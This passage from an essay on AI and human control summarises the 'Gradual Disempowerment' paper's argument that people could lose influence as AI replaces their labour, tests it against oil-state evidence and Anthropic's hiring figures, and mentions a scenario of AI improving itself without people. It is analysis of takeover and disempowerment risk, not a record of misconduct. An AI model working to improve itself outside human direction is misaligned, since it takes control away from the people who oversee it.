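None of this is yet the undirected growth that Ellul described. Anthropic's executives decide how much computing power to buy and, as their delay of the next model shows, when to start training. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* sets out three futures that the company considers possible: progress stalls, progress continues under human direction, or AI improves itself without people. Anthropic places itself on the second path. According to Vlădescu, its co-founder Jack Clark now thinks AI could build itself by 2027, a year earlier than he used to expect.

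### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could also lose control without any machine disobeying. The paper observes that companies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Besides voting and protesting, people can strike, leave or refuse orders, and institutions have had to take this into account.

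If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, competition gives each institution a reason to replace them. A ministry that uses AI officials has fewer staff who might object to a cruel policy. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on taxing its citizens' wages. These losses of influence also reinforce one another, since firms that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that people could eventually lose too much influence to recover it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

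People could become richer while this happened. Suppose a country's output is 100 and workers receive 60% of it. If output grows to 1,000 and the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 100 instead of 60, which makes them two-thirds better off. But employers now spend a tenth of their income on wages instead of most of it, so a threat to strike would probably worry them much less.

Countries with a lot of oil offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests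 that strong institutions can survive when a state needs its citizens' taxes less, though Norway still needs its citizens to work.

Critics of the argument point out that people don't get all their influence from being useful. Pensioners have stopped working, but politicians in many democracies are afraid to offend them because they vote. People who own shares in AI companies would have a claim on the profits whether or not they had jobs. Citizens could also ask their own AI systems to explain a bill in parliament or warn them about a company's plans. If those systems were loyal and capable, citizens might understand politics better than they do now.

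Kulveit and his co-authors can reply that votes and property depend on institutions to enforce them, and that a loyal assistant may be little help against opponents with much more powerful ones. Their reply is strongest for people who own very little. But a few owners might then keep control while everyone else lost it, and saying that humanity had lost power to AI would be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, doubt an earlier step in the argument because they expect people to remain necessary as supervisors.

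Anthropic's own workforce is a small early test of that step. According to the Russian report, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's new technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. But its technical teams were still growing, and Anthropic cautions that AI may not be the only cause. Rai reports that total staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 86-fold, so the company now needs far fewer people for each dollar it earns.

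If that pattern spread to whole economies, people would have a reason to secure their position early. Workers can bargain for shares in a company, or for laws that protect their income, while the company and the government still need them. Any promise they won later would depend much more on goodwill.
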